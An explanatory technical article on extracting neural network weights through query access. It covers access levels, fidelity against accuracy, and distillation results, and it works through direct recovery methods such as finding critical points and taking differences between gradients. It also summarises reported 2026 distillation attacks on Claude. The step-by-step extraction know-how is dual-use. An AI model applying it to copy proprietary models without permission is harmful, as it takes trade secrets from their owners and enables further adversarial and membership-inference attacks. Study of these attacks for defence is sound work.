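# Extracting neural network weights by combining training with equation solving

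## What does it mean to extract a neural network, and how is a copy judged?

A model extraction attack rebuilds a machine learning model from the answers it returns to inputs that the attacker chooses. The typical target is a model offered through a paid web service. Customers send in a photograph or a page of text and receive a prediction, while the provider keeps the model's *weights*, the numbers set by training that determine every prediction, on its own servers. NIST (2025), the US standards body, classifies extraction as a privacy attack in its guide to attacks on machine learning, because extraction reveals confidential information about the model.

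Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, point out that companies treat accurate networks as trade secrets, and that anyone who holds the weights can more easily craft inputs that fool the network or reconstruct faces from its training data. They also treat extraction as a problem in cryptanalysis. An attacker who can choose messages and see them encrypted tries to work out a cipher's secret key. Similarly, an attacker who can choose a network's inputs and see its outputs tries to work out its secret weights. Cipher designers spent decades learning to defeat such attacks, but neural network designers aim for accuracy, and ordinary training does nothing to hide the weights.

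The *victim* is the network under attack. The *oracle* is the interface that takes the attacker's inputs and returns the victim's answers. Each exchange counts as one query. A *surrogate* is a network that the attacker trains to imitate the victim's answers.

### A function made of flat pieces

Most of the work on computing weights outright concerns one design, the fully connected network with ReLU activations. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, write it with one formula per layer, which for ReLU comes to:

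h₀ = x

hᵢ = ReLU(Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), for the hidden layers i = 1, …, r

f(x) = Aᵣ₊₁hᵣ + bᵣ₊₁

Here x is the input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, Aᵢ is a matrix of weights, and bᵢ is a list of constants called *biases*. Each row of Aᵢ and the matching entry of bᵢ make up a *neuron*. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron is *on* at an input where its weighted sum plus bias is positive, and *off* elsewhere. The last layer has no ReLU and produces the *logits*, one raw score per class. The network predicts the class with the largest logit.

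A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output (2-2-1 in the usual shorthand) is small enough to work through by hand:

n₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1)

n₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3)

f = 3n₁ − 2n₂ + 1

At the input (1, 1), the sum in n₁ is 2, so n₁ is on, and the sum in n₂ is −1, so n₂ is off. The output is 3·2 + 1 = 7. Wherever n₁ is on and n₂ is off, the output is 6x₁ − 3x₂ + 4. At (2, 2) both neurons are on, and the formula becomes 4x₁ − 5x₂ + 10. Where n₁ is on, the function is therefore linear (strictly, linear plus a constant) on each side of the line x₁ + x₂ = 3. The line is a crease where the slopes jump from (6, −3) to (4, −5). The difference, (−2, −2), equals the incoming weights of n₂, (1, 1), times its outgoing weight, −2. Attacks that compute weights use differences of this kind.

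Deeper networks work the same way. As long as the same neurons stay on, ReLU multiplies each neuron's sum by a fixed 1 or 0, so the whole network multiplies its input by a single matrix, Aᵣ₊₁DᵣAᵣ···D₁A₁, and adds a constant. Dᵢ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron in layer i that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) calls a region of inputs that share one on/off pattern a ReLU cell. The number of cells grows with the size of the network, since N neurons allow up to 2ᴺ patterns, although not all of them need occur.

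### Five levels of access

How much an attacker learns from one query depends on what the oracle returns. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues distinguished five levels of output in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), and Biswas and colleagues still use them. The right-hand column shows the oracle's answer at each level for a picture whose logits are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −1 for fox.

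| Access | What the oracle returns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | The most likely class | cat |
| Label and score | The most likely class and its probability | cat 70.5% |
| Top-k scores | The k most likely classes and their probabilities | cat 70.5%, dog 25.9% (k = 2) |
| All scores | Every class and its probability | cat 70.5%, dog 25.9%, fox 3.5% |
| Logits | The raw scores | 2, 1, −1 |

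Softmax computes the percentages by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all classes. An attacker who has the answer in one row can work out every row above it, but generally none below it.

An attacker who sees the full set of scores instead of the logits loses little information. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) note in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged, so logits of 12, 11 and 9 yield the same percentages as 2, 1 and −1. The attacker can still recover the differences between logits if the oracle returns enough decimals, because the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference of their logits. A hard label, by contrast, carries at most log₂ K bits for K classes, or about 3.3 bits for ten classes. Biswas and colleagues state this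 limit but warn against reading it as a minimum number of queries for recovering weights.

Ito and colleagues, following earlier work, also assume that the attacker knows the number and width of the layers and can submit any list of real numbers as input, including lists that no camera would produce.

### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

An attacker may want a copy that predicts correctly or one that matches the victim, and a copy can do one without the other. *Task accuracy* is the share of inputs, drawn from the task's own distribution, on which the copy predicts the true class. *Fidelity*, or agreement, is the share of inputs from a stated distribution on which the copy and victim predict the same class, whether or not it is correct. *Functional equivalence* is the strictest standard and requires the copy to give the same output as the victim on every possible input.

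Suppose a victim sorts ten photographs into cats and dogs and gets eight right, mislabeling two dogs as cats. A surrogate that labels all ten correctly has an accuracy of 100%, compared with the victim's 80%, but its fidelity is only 80% because it disagrees with the victim on those two dogs. A surrogate that makes only the same two mistakes has an accuracy of 80% and a fidelity of 100%. A faithful copy must therefore reproduce the victim's mistakes, and the fidelity of a surrogate that makes no mistakes equals the victim's accuracy.

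Real networks show the same effect. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) trained a victim on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then trained a surrogate of the same architecture on the victim's hard labels for 45,000 of the pictures. The victim classified 93.61% of 10,000 test pictures correctly and the surrogate 96.67%, but the two agreed on only 93.50%. The surrogate reproduced 98% of the victim's correct answers but only 135 (21%) of its 639 mistakes. The surrogate was probably more accurate because it started from weights trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, while the victim was trained from scratch.

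Oliynyk and colleagues tabulate 44 earlier papers on copying image classifiers. Of these, 26 report only accuracy, so they don't show whether the copies make the same mistakes as the victim models.

Perfect fidelity on a test set does not guarantee functional equivalence. Jagielski and colleagues illustrate this with a victim that uses a straight line to divide points on a plane into two classes. A copy whose line is tilted slightly, but not enough to cross any of the test points, agrees with the victim on all of them. The two classifiers still give different labels to any input that falls in the narrow wedge between their lines. A fidelity figure therefore applies only to the distribution of inputs used to measure it. Ito and colleagues, for instance, attack networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing but measure agreement on Gaussian random noise, so agreement on real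 pictures could be higher or lower.

Finite precision complicates the strict standard, because even an attack that is exact in theory leaves rounding errors in the copy. Carlini and colleagues allow for these errors with two tolerances. Networks f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ for an x drawn from the set. Ito and colleagues use the same name for label-only access, but require only that the two predicted labels agree with probability at least 1 − ε under a stated distribution. This sets a threshold on fidelity, which is a weaker claim than the name suggests.

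### Why outputs never pin down the exact weights

Functional equivalence is also the most an attacker can achieve. Many different sets of weights compute the same function, so no number of queries can reveal the victim's exact weights.

One reason is that the neurons in a layer can be reordered without changing any output, as when n₁ and n₂ in the small network above are swapped along with their outgoing weights. A layer of 16 neurons has about 21 trillion possible orders, and there is no way to tell from the outputs which one the original network uses.

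The other reason is scale. If we multiply the incoming weights and bias of n₁ by 5 and divide its outgoing weight by 5, the neuron becomes ReLU(10x₁ − 5x₂ + 5) and its outgoing weight drops from 3 to 0.6. The next layer's bias stays at 1. At the input (1, 1), the neuron now produces 10 instead of 2, but it still contributes 0.6·10 = 3·2 = 6 to the output. Its contribution is unchanged by the rescaling at every input and for every positive factor c, since ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z).

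A negative factor changes the function the network computes. Multiplying the incoming weights, the bias and the outgoing weight of n₁ by −1 makes its sum at (1, 1) equal −2, so the neuron switches off and the output falls from 7 to 1. An attacker who knows a neuron's weights only up to a multiple must therefore still find the right sign, which is one of the harder steps in practice.

Jagielski and colleagues point out that one can also insert a *dead neuron*, which is off on every input, without changing any output. If the victim contains dead neurons, an attacker cannot learn anything about their incoming weights from queries.

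Order and scale matter little to the attacker, since any equivalent network will do. Ito and colleagues rescale each hidden neuron so that its incoming weights, taken as a vector, have length 1. It would be worse if the function also left other weights undetermined. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has an open set of weight settings, meaning one in which every weight has room to vary a little, that the function determines completely apart from order and scale. For these settings, the number of independent quantities to recover is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, or 9 − 2 = 7 for the small network above. The theorem does not guarantee that a given trained network lies in that set. Grillo and Montúfar also construct networks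 in which no neuron is superfluous but some weights can still vary without changing the function.

The family of networks an attacker cannot tell apart grows again when the attacker sees only labels, because multiplying all logits by the same positive number, or adding the same function of the input to each of them, preserves every label. Biswas and colleagues therefore report agreement separately from weight recovery, and do not treat high agreement as proof that an attack has found the weights.

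### Who wants which copy

Jagielski and colleagues sort attackers by motive into theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants to use the victim model without paying for it. *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) explains that such an attacker should prefer a copy that is right where the victim is wrong, so the copy should be judged by its accuracy.

The large cases of 2026 fit this description. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six China-based companies of the practice in a joint security advisory, and report that it shortened their development times and cut their training costs. Both documents describe copying a model's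 abilities, which requires neither its weights nor its errors. The attacker's savings are less certain than the motive suggests. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) found that extraction attacks often don't save the attacker the cost of collecting data, because they implicitly rely on inputs that resemble the victim's own training data.

In reconnaissance, the attacker uses the copy to prepare a later attack on the victim, so the copy should match the victim even where the victim is wrong. The later attack may use *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err. The attacker can compute the alterations from the copy's weights and then submit the altered inputs to the victim. More of them succeed when the copy follows the victim more closely. Another possible attack is *membership inference*, which tries to determine whether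 a particular record was in the training data. NIST gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where being in the data reveals that a person has the disease. For membership inference, the copy should reproduce the victim's confidence as well as its labels, so label agreement alone can overstate how useful a copy is.

The attacker's goal affects the choice of method. *Direct recovery* aims at functional equivalence and computes the weights by solving equations based on the oracle's answers, without training. *Learning-based extraction*, or distillation, trains a surrogate on the answers. This suits a thief well, but the surrogate reproduces only some of the victim's mistakes. A *hybrid attack* recovers some weights directly and uses training to obtain or correct the others.

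## How closely can a copy trained only on a model's answers match it?

A trained copy can agree with the original model on almost every test input, but so far only in favorable cases and often only after millions of queries. In work presented in 2020, Jagielski and colleagues could not get past about 94% agreement with a small clothing classifier, and they concluded that training alone could not produce a truly faithful copy. In 2025 another group reached 99% agreement with a larger network, using 50 million queries. The 94% limit turned out to be specific to the earlier set-up. Agreement on harder tasks is still much lower.

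### From answers to a trained copy

The attacker gathers inputs, such as unlabeled photographs for an image classifier, submits them to the oracle and stores the answers. The attacker then trains a surrogate network on these pairs, using the oracle's answers in place of human labels. Many attacks repeat this process several times, using the partly trained surrogate to choose the next inputs.

Training lowers a *loss*, a number that measures how far the surrogate's output is from its target. When the oracle returns scores, the usual loss is the cross-entropy:

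H(y, p) = −Σₖ yₖ log pₖ

Here yₖ is the victim's probability for class k and pₖ is the surrogate's. For the picture where the oracle returned cat 70.5%, dog 25.9% and fox 3.5%, a surrogate that starts at 50%, 40% and 10% has a loss of 0.81. The loss is lowest, at 0.71, when the surrogate's probabilities equal the victim's. The slope of the loss with respect to each of the surrogate's logits is pₖ − yₖ, or about −0.21 for cat and 0.14 for dog. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, so the cat logit rises and the dog logit falls. If the oracle returns only a hard label, the target becomes 100% cat.

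Attackers can also soften the scores to give the less likely classes more influence. Jagielski and colleagues raised each probability to the power 1/1.5 and rescaled the results to add up to 1. This would turn the scores above into 60.7%, 31.1% and 8.2%.

How closely a copy matches the model depends heavily on the inputs the attacker chooses. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 attacks on image classifiers. Some used pictures from the same distribution as the victim's training data, others used a different collection for the same task or unrelated pictures, and some used no real pictures at all. The paper also tested the effect of this choice in separate CIFAR-10 experiments where the attacker saw only labels. With 1,000 queries, fidelity was about 84% for pictures from the victim's distribution, 72% for pictures from a related collection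 and 68% for artificial images. With 20,000 queries, fidelity rose to about 93%, 89% and 79%.

Better image generators may narrow that gap. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained copies on pictures generated by diffusion models. They used a hundredth of the queries that earlier attacks needed, and adversarial examples built with their copies fooled the victim model 98.68% of the time.

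### Getting by with fewer queries

Queries cost money, and Jagielski and Papernot note that a large number of them may reveal the attacker. The attacker can reduce the number needed through *active learning*, which means querying the inputs on which the surrogate is least certain. Another option is *semi-supervised learning*, which also trains the surrogate on pictures the attacker never submits, using the surrogate's own predictions as labels. This can work well because similar pictures can be grouped without labels, so a few answers may be enough to name the groups.

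Jagielski and colleagues tested MixMatch, a method that combines guessed labels with random alterations of the pictures. They attacked one victim trained on CIFAR-10 and another on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The victims' accuracies were 95.75% and 97.36%, respectively. Each cell below gives the copy's accuracy, then its fidelity.

| Victim's data | Training method | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
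|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Supervised only | 53.35% / 53.61% | 73.47% / 73.96% | 86.51% / 87.37% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch | 87.98% / 88.79% | 90.63% / 91.39% | 93.29% / 93.99% |
| SVHN | Supervised only | 79.25% / 79.48% | 89.47% / 89.87% | 94.25% / 94.71% |
| SVHN | MixMatch | 95.82% / 96.38% | 96.87% / 97.45% | 97.07% / 97.61% |

On both datasets, MixMatch with 250 queries beat supervised training with 4,000. However, the attacker in this test already had all of the victim's training images, without their labels, so the method reduced the number of queries but not the work of collecting data.

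The fidelity figures are also less impressive than they look, because two accurate classifiers agree on most inputs anyway. If the victim's accuracy is A and the copy's fidelity is F, the two networks disagree on a share 1 − F of the inputs. Even if the victim is wrong on all of those inputs, the copy must repeat at least (F − A)/(1 − A) of the victim's mistakes. For MixMatch with 4,000 queries on CIFAR-10, F is smaller than A, so this minimum is zero. A classifier that made no mistakes would agree with that victim on 95.75% of the pictures, more often than the copy did, even if it was built without querying the victim.

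### A victim with 193 million parameters

Jagielski and colleagues also attacked a much larger image classifier, with 193 million parameters, trained on one billion Instagram pictures. It chose the correct one of 1,000 classes for 84.2% of ImageNet's test pictures. The attacker had ImageNet's training pictures without their labels and submitted either about 130,000 of them or all 1.3 million.

For the smaller budget, the researchers added a second task. They turned each picture by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and trained the surrogate to predict the rotation. This required no queries because the attacker already knew the right answers, and it made the surrogate learn shapes that also helped with the main task. The best copy reached an accuracy of 64.5%. The same training with ImageNet's own labels gave 62.5%, so the victim's answers were more useful than the original labels. The copy was still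 about 20 points less accurate than the victim.

The paper reports fidelity for this attack only on a looser measure based on the five most likely classes. With all 1.3 million queries, the larger of two surrogate designs scored 96.24%. The same design scored 95.11% when the researchers trained it on ImageNet's labels without querying the victim model. The queries therefore added just over one percentage point, and most of the agreement came from two good classifiers correctly labeling the same pictures.

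### The randomness experiment

Jagielski and colleagues tested how closely a trained copy could match its victim when the attacker had nearly every advantage. They trained a victim on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, and then trained copies on its answers. Such training varies from run to run because the starting weights are random, and so is the order in which the pictures are grouped into batches. Graphics processors (GPUs) may also add up the same numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding. The researchers gave some copies the victim's starting weights, some its batch order and some both, with ten runs for each setting. The table shows the resulting fidelity.

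| Inputs | Neither shared | Same starting weights | Same batch order | Both shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test pictures | 93.4% | 93.1% | 93.2% | 93.7% |
| Adversarial examples | 67.1% | 65.3% | 65.4% | 73.6% |
| Uniform random inputs | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% | 65.7% |

The victim was right on about 90% of the test pictures, so a fidelity of 93.4% means that the copies repeated at least a third of its mistakes. Sharing both sources of randomness raised fidelity by only 0.3 points on test pictures but by 5.5 points on random inputs. The copies disagreed with the victim mostly on unusual pictures. By some measures of how typical a picture is, nearly all of the 90 models trained for the experiment agreed with the victim on the most typical half of the test set.

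Another reason for the low scores on random inputs is that an attacker who submits only pictures of clothing learns little about how the model classifies noise. An attacker who cared about such inputs could submit them too.

Jagielski and colleagues concluded that even an attacker with the victim's exact training set could not exceed a fidelity of about 93.4%. They attributed the 6.3% disagreement remaining in the last column to the GPU, but the design they describe does not isolate that cause. The victim learned from the dataset's labels, whereas the copies learned from the victim's answers. Those answers differ from the labels wherever the victim errs on a training picture, and if the oracle returns probabilities, almost every training target differs a little. The remaining disagreement could therefore come from the labels, the GPU or both. In their own summary, Jagielski and Papernot instead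 describe running the defender's learning algorithm twice, which would have kept the labels the same.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, repeatedly trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10 with identical labels, varying one source of randomness at a time. When only the GPU's low-level software library varied, pairs of networks gave different answers on 10.5% of the test pictures, compared with 10.7% when all the sources varied.

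Training amplifies tiny differences. Summers and Dinneen changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows. After three passes through the data, the altered network's accuracy differed from the original's by more than ten points. Both networks ended at about 90% accuracy. But over repeated trials, this change produced nearly as much variation between finished networks as all the other sources of variation combined.

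Hardware randomness alone is therefore enough to prevent an exact replay of training, so that part of the 2020 argument holds. Attackers can turn the randomness off on their own machines, which reduces speed by around 15%. But if the victim model's owner left it on during the original run, attackers cannot reproduce that run's rounding, because the library provides no seed for repeating it.

Chance in training does not prevent a copy from reaching high fidelity, because an attacker doesn't need to repeat the victim's training run. Each new answer rules out some of the networks that fit all the earlier answers, but the Fashion-MNIST copies learned from one fixed set of pictures. Theory does rule out efficient learning for certain deep random networks, for reasons that don't depend on chance in training.

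### Why some copies match and others do not

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues tested whether training on more of a model's answers makes a copy match it more closely. They trained a small network on 200 pictures of handwritten digits, and it reached a test accuracy of 84 to 86%. They then trained copies with the same architecture on its scores for 60,000 digits and up to about 700,000 other handwritten characters. With enough of these pictures, the copies agreed with the original on more than 99% of the test set. The original was wrong on roughly one test picture in seven, so the copies must have repeated more than 90% of its mistakes. Ordinary training can produce a very faithful copy, at least of a small network on an easy task.

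The same approach did much worse on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs. Stanton and colleagues trained copies of a 56-layer victim, with the same design, on the original 50,000 pictures plus up to 50,000 generated ones. Test agreement rose as they added pictures but stayed below 80%. They also tried many ways of altering the training pictures, using an ensemble of five networks as the victim, and the best one brought agreement to 86%. Copies trained on the answers of a completely different victim often did nearly as well, which again suggests that much of the agreement came from shared correct answers.

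The copies did not match the victim even on the pictures used to train them, so more queries alone would not have solved the problem. In a simpler experiment with a 20-layer network, agreement on the training pictures was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. The copy had the same architecture as the victim, so a set of weights that matched it perfectly existed, but gradient descent did not find it.

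Stanton and colleagues then moved the starting point. They set the copy's initial weights to

θ_copy = λθ_victim + (1 − λ)θ_random

where θ_victim stands for the victim's finished weights. With λ at 0.25 or less, training still ended in a poor solution. At 0.375 the copy suddenly reached nearly 100% agreement. The victim's own *starting* weights gave no such benefit, with 77.1% test agreement compared with 77.2% for a random start. This fits the Fashion-MNIST result, where shared starting weights did not help on their own. A useful head start must lie close to where the victim's training ended, and an attacker who sees only answers has to estimate that place from queries.

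### Raising fidelity since 2025

In *Unlocking High-Fidelity Learning* (2025), Xiao, Hu and colleagues tried to make the copy match the victim model more closely by adding three components to existing attacks in which the victim returns probabilities. They estimated some of the victim's weights and started the copy from them, made each layer of the copy five times as wide as the victim's, and finished with extra training on all the queries collected so far.

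The estimate relies on Stein's lemma, a result in statistics. If the attacker draws inputs x from a standard normal distribution, the average of output times input equals the average slope of the output. An input can affect the output only through the first layer, so every slope is a combination of the first layer's weight rows. For example, in the small network from the previous section, the slopes (6, −3) and (4, −5) are both combinations of the incoming weights (2, −1) and (1, 1). Xiao and colleagues averaged over many queries, then separated the combinations into individual rows with an algorithm that looks for sparse solutions. For other input distributions, they trained an additional network to supply the quantity that replaces x.

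They applied these components to three attacks. DFME and MAZE generate their own inputs, with up to 10 million queries for Fashion-MNIST and 50 million for CIFAR-10. ActiveThief selects from a pool of real pictures, 100,000 for the Fashion-MNIST victim and 50,000 for the CIFAR-10 victim. The Fashion-MNIST victim had an accuracy of 89.88%, and the CIFAR-10 victim 90.13%. The table gives the fidelity of each original attack, then with each of the first two components added alone, and with all three added together.

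| Victim's data | Attack | Original | Estimated start only | Wider copy only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | DFME | 58.63% | 76.42% | 92.66% | 94.32% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MAZE | 71.47% | 78.02% | 92.53% | 96.50% |
| Fashion-MNIST | ActiveThief | 78.07% | 78.84% | 84.50% | 86.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | DFME | 91.35% | 91.72% | 97.92% | 98.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | MAZE | 68.82% | 70.84% | 71.58% | 82.54% |
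| CIFAR-10 | ActiveThief | 83.54% | 84.07% | 87.34% | 87.86% |

At 98.99% fidelity, the best CIFAR-10 copy must have repeated about 90% of the victim's mistakes. Even the wider copy without estimated weights, a pure learning attack, must have repeated 79% of them. When Xiao and colleagues gave the original ActiveThief the victim's architecture, starting weights, training data and optimizer settings, it reached only 94.25% fidelity. That is close to the 2020 result and supports the view that the earlier limit applied to repeating a training run on a fixed set of pictures.

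Widening the copy helped more than using the estimated weights in every row of the table. The estimates were only 16% closer to the victim's first-layer weights than random ones for Fashion-MNIST, and 6% closer for CIFAR-10. Width also helped more than depth, since a 50-layer copy of the 18-layer CIFAR-10 victim reached just 82.80% with DFME. Stanton and colleagues had found that larger copies barely helped when they distilled an ensemble, so the benefit of width may depend on the very large number of queries. DFME did not require the exact architecture of the CIFAR-10 victim, as a 24-layer copy still reached 98.82%. On Fashion-MNIST, a mismatched architecture lowered the best result to 87.41%.

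Copies with higher fidelity were more useful for mounting other attacks on the victim. With MAZE on Fashion-MNIST, the share of adversarial examples that transferred from the copy to the victim rose from 17% to 99%. The accuracy of membership inference on that victim rose by less than half a percentage point, but with the DFME copy on CIFAR-10 it rose from 72% to 82%.

The 99% result is exceptional, and other recent figures are far lower. *ADS-C* (2026), which tests a proposed defense, reports that copies of undefended victims agreed with them on 83% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 49% of CIFAR-100 pictures. Biswas and colleagues obtained only 50 to 53% with the distillation baseline for their CIFAR-10 victims. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that copies with the victim's own architecture never agreed with it completely. These experiments differ in architecture, number of queries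 and type of answer, so their figures cannot be used to rank the methods.

More queries do not always improve the match either. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) reports that two attacks on language models lost fidelity sharply when the query budget grew to 10,000, although the copies kept their abilities. Both attacks trained the copy on a fixed pool of the victim's responses. A third attack, which chose queries and trained the copy differently, kept its fidelity at the same budget, but its copy lost some ability.

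Almost all of these image results come from tests on test pictures. *SoK* (2026), a review of extraction attacks that exploit explanations of a model's predictions, recommends plotting fidelity against the number of queries. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) plots this for both test pictures and random inputs. Xiao and colleagues measured their 98.99% on an evaluation set for the task, so that figure may not hold on noise, where the 2020 copies did worst.

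## How can weights be computed from a network's outputs?

For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, direct recovery takes about 12 queries per weight, and the copy agrees with the victim on nearly every test picture, including those the victim gets wrong. The method needs a more capable oracle than training does, one that returns logits to about 16 digits and accepts any list of numbers as input. The network must also have fewer hidden neurons than inputs.

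### Models without a hidden layer

Logistic regression, a simple and widely used classifier for two classes, has no hidden neurons. It computes one weighted sum and turns it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

Here w·x stands for w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … and β is the bias. A model with d inputs has d weights and one bias, so the attacker faces d + 1 unknowns. The formula can be inverted:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

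The oracle's answer gives the left-hand side, and the attacker chose x, so each query yields one linear equation. With d + 1 queries, the attacker can solve for all the unknowns, as long as the equations are linearly independent.

Suppose a model with two inputs returns 73.11% at (0, 0), 95.26% at (1, 0) and 50% at (0, 1). The left-hand sides are 1, 3 and 0 after rounding. The query at (0, 0) gives the bias, β = 1. The other two queries then give w₁ = 3 − 1 = 2 and w₂ = 0 − 1 = −1.

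*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reports running this attack on models trained on public datasets. The copies predicted the same class as the originals on every test input and every random input tried, and their probabilities differed by less than a billionth. The attack took 41 queries on average and at most 113, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices at the time. The number of queries depends on the number of inputs the model takes, not on the amount of training data, so a model doesn't cost more to copy because it was expensive to train.

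With more than two classes, each class has its own weights, and softmax makes every probability depend on all of them. Tramèr and colleagues solved the resulting equations numerically, and 530 queries gave a perfect copy of a five-class model with 530 unknowns. The differences between logits can be computed from the probabilities and give linear equations, so an attacker would need only 106 queries for that model's 105 inputs.

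A hidden layer makes the problem much harder because the outgoing weights multiply the incoming ones, and a ReLU neuron drops out of the equation for any input that turns it off. Tramèr and colleagues fitted a network with 20 hidden neurons and 2,225 unknowns by gradient descent, which amounts to training a surrogate. The copy agreed with the victim on 98.68% of test inputs after 2,225 queries and on 99.96% after 11,125. Gradient descent can stall at weights that are not quite right, as happened to many of the trained copies in the previous section.

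An attack on a ReLU network also has to choose its later queries based on earlier answers. For logistic regression, the attacker can fix the queries in advance, because any d + 1 independent inputs will do. But *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) proves that for any finite set of inputs, there are two different ReLU networks, each with only three hidden neurons, that give the same outputs on the whole set. This is possible because three neurons can form a narrow spike that fits between the chosen inputs.

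### What a jump in slope reveals

The following network has three inputs and two hidden neurons, p and q:

p = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1)

q = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 1)

O(x) = 3p − 2q + 0.5

The attacker knows that the network has two hidden neurons but knows none of its parameters. Suppose for now that the oracle also returns the *gradient*, the slope of the output with respect to each input. At (0, 1, 0) only q is on, and the gradient is −2·(1, 1, 1) = (−2, −2, −2). At (2, 1, 0) both neurons are on, and the gradient is (4, −5, −2). Subtracting the first gradient from the second cancels q's contribution and leaves (6, −3, 0), which is p's incoming weights, (2, −1, 0), times its outgoing weight, 3.

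*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) uses this observation to attack services that explain a prediction by showing which parts of the input affected it most. Many such explanations are gradients or close to them. The attack searches along a random line for pairs of nearby inputs with different gradients. If only one neuron switches on or off between the two inputs, the difference between the gradients equals that neuron's incoming weights times its outgoing weight, or the negative of that product.

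The attack provably finds a functionally equivalent copy, with high probability, after on the order of h log h gradient queries, where h is the number of hidden neurons. The number of queries does not depend on the number of inputs, d, because each gradient already contains d numbers. An attacker who sees only outputs can estimate each gradient by changing one input at a time, which raises the total to the order of dh log h queries.

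The proof covers networks without biases, and Milli and colleagues did not run this version of the attack on real networks. In 2019, Jagielski and colleagues turned it into a working attack that uses only logits and handles biases. For each neuron, the attack finds a point where the neuron switches, measures the ratios between its weights and determines their overall sign. It then solves for the last layer.

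### Finding where each neuron switches

A *critical point* is an input at which exactly one ReLU neuron switches between off and on because its weighted sum plus bias is zero. To find critical points, the attacker picks two random lists of numbers, u and v, and varies t to move along the line u + tv. Each neuron's sum changes at a constant rate along the line, so it crosses zero once unless the line is parallel to the neuron's boundary. A long enough segment of the line therefore contains one critical point for every hidden neuron. Following the earlier analysis, Jagielski and colleagues set the range of t from −h² to h².

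In the example, let u = (0, 1, 0) and v = (1, 0, 0), so that the inputs on the line are (t, 1, 0).

| Part of the line | Neurons on | Output | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| t below −2 | none | 0.5 | 0 |
| t from −2 to 1 | q | −2t − 3.5 | −2 |
| t above 1 | p and q | 4t − 9.5 | 4 |

The attacker sees only outputs but can estimate the slope at any t from two nearby queries. If the slopes at the two ends of an interval differ, the interval contains a critical point. An ordinary binary search would then halve the interval repeatedly, gaining one bit of precision each time.

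Jagielski and colleagues found a faster way to find a critical point. At t = 0 the output is −3.5 and the slope is −2, while at t = 3 the output is 2.5 and the slope is 4. The two straight lines with these values and slopes meet at t = 1, at an output of −5.5. A query at t = 1 does return −5.5, so the attacker accepts (1, 1, 0) as the only critical point in the interval. This takes five queries and gives more than 20 binary digits of precision.

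If the interval contains several critical points, the prediction usually fails and the attacker splits the interval. But sometimes the prediction is correct anyway. Between t = −4 and t = 3, the outer lines meet at t = 2.5, giving a predicted output of 0.5. The actual output is also 0.5, because 2.5 lies on the right-hand piece. The attacker would accept a false critical point and miss both real ones. Carlini and colleagues describe such cases as pathological and say they do not occur in practice. The attacker could catch the error in this example by comparing the slopes just to the left and right of 2.5, which are equal. Splitting the interval at −0.5 then leads to the true critical points, at t = −2 and t = 1.

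Equal slopes at both ends of an interval are a more serious problem, because the search takes them to mean that nothing happens in between. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, give a counterexample with one input and three neurons:

F(x) = ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − a − δ) − ReLU(2x − 2a − δ)

This function is zero except for a small bump between a and a + δ. The slope is zero on both sides of the bump, so the search misses it unless a query happens to land on it.

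Jagielski and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the rows of the first weight matrix are *linearly independent*, so no neuron's incoming weights are a weighted sum of the others'. The bump violates this assumption because its three neurons have incoming weights 1, 1 and 2. When the rows are independent and every neuron affects the output, two different on/off patterns always have different gradients, and the difference will almost certainly be detectable along a random line.

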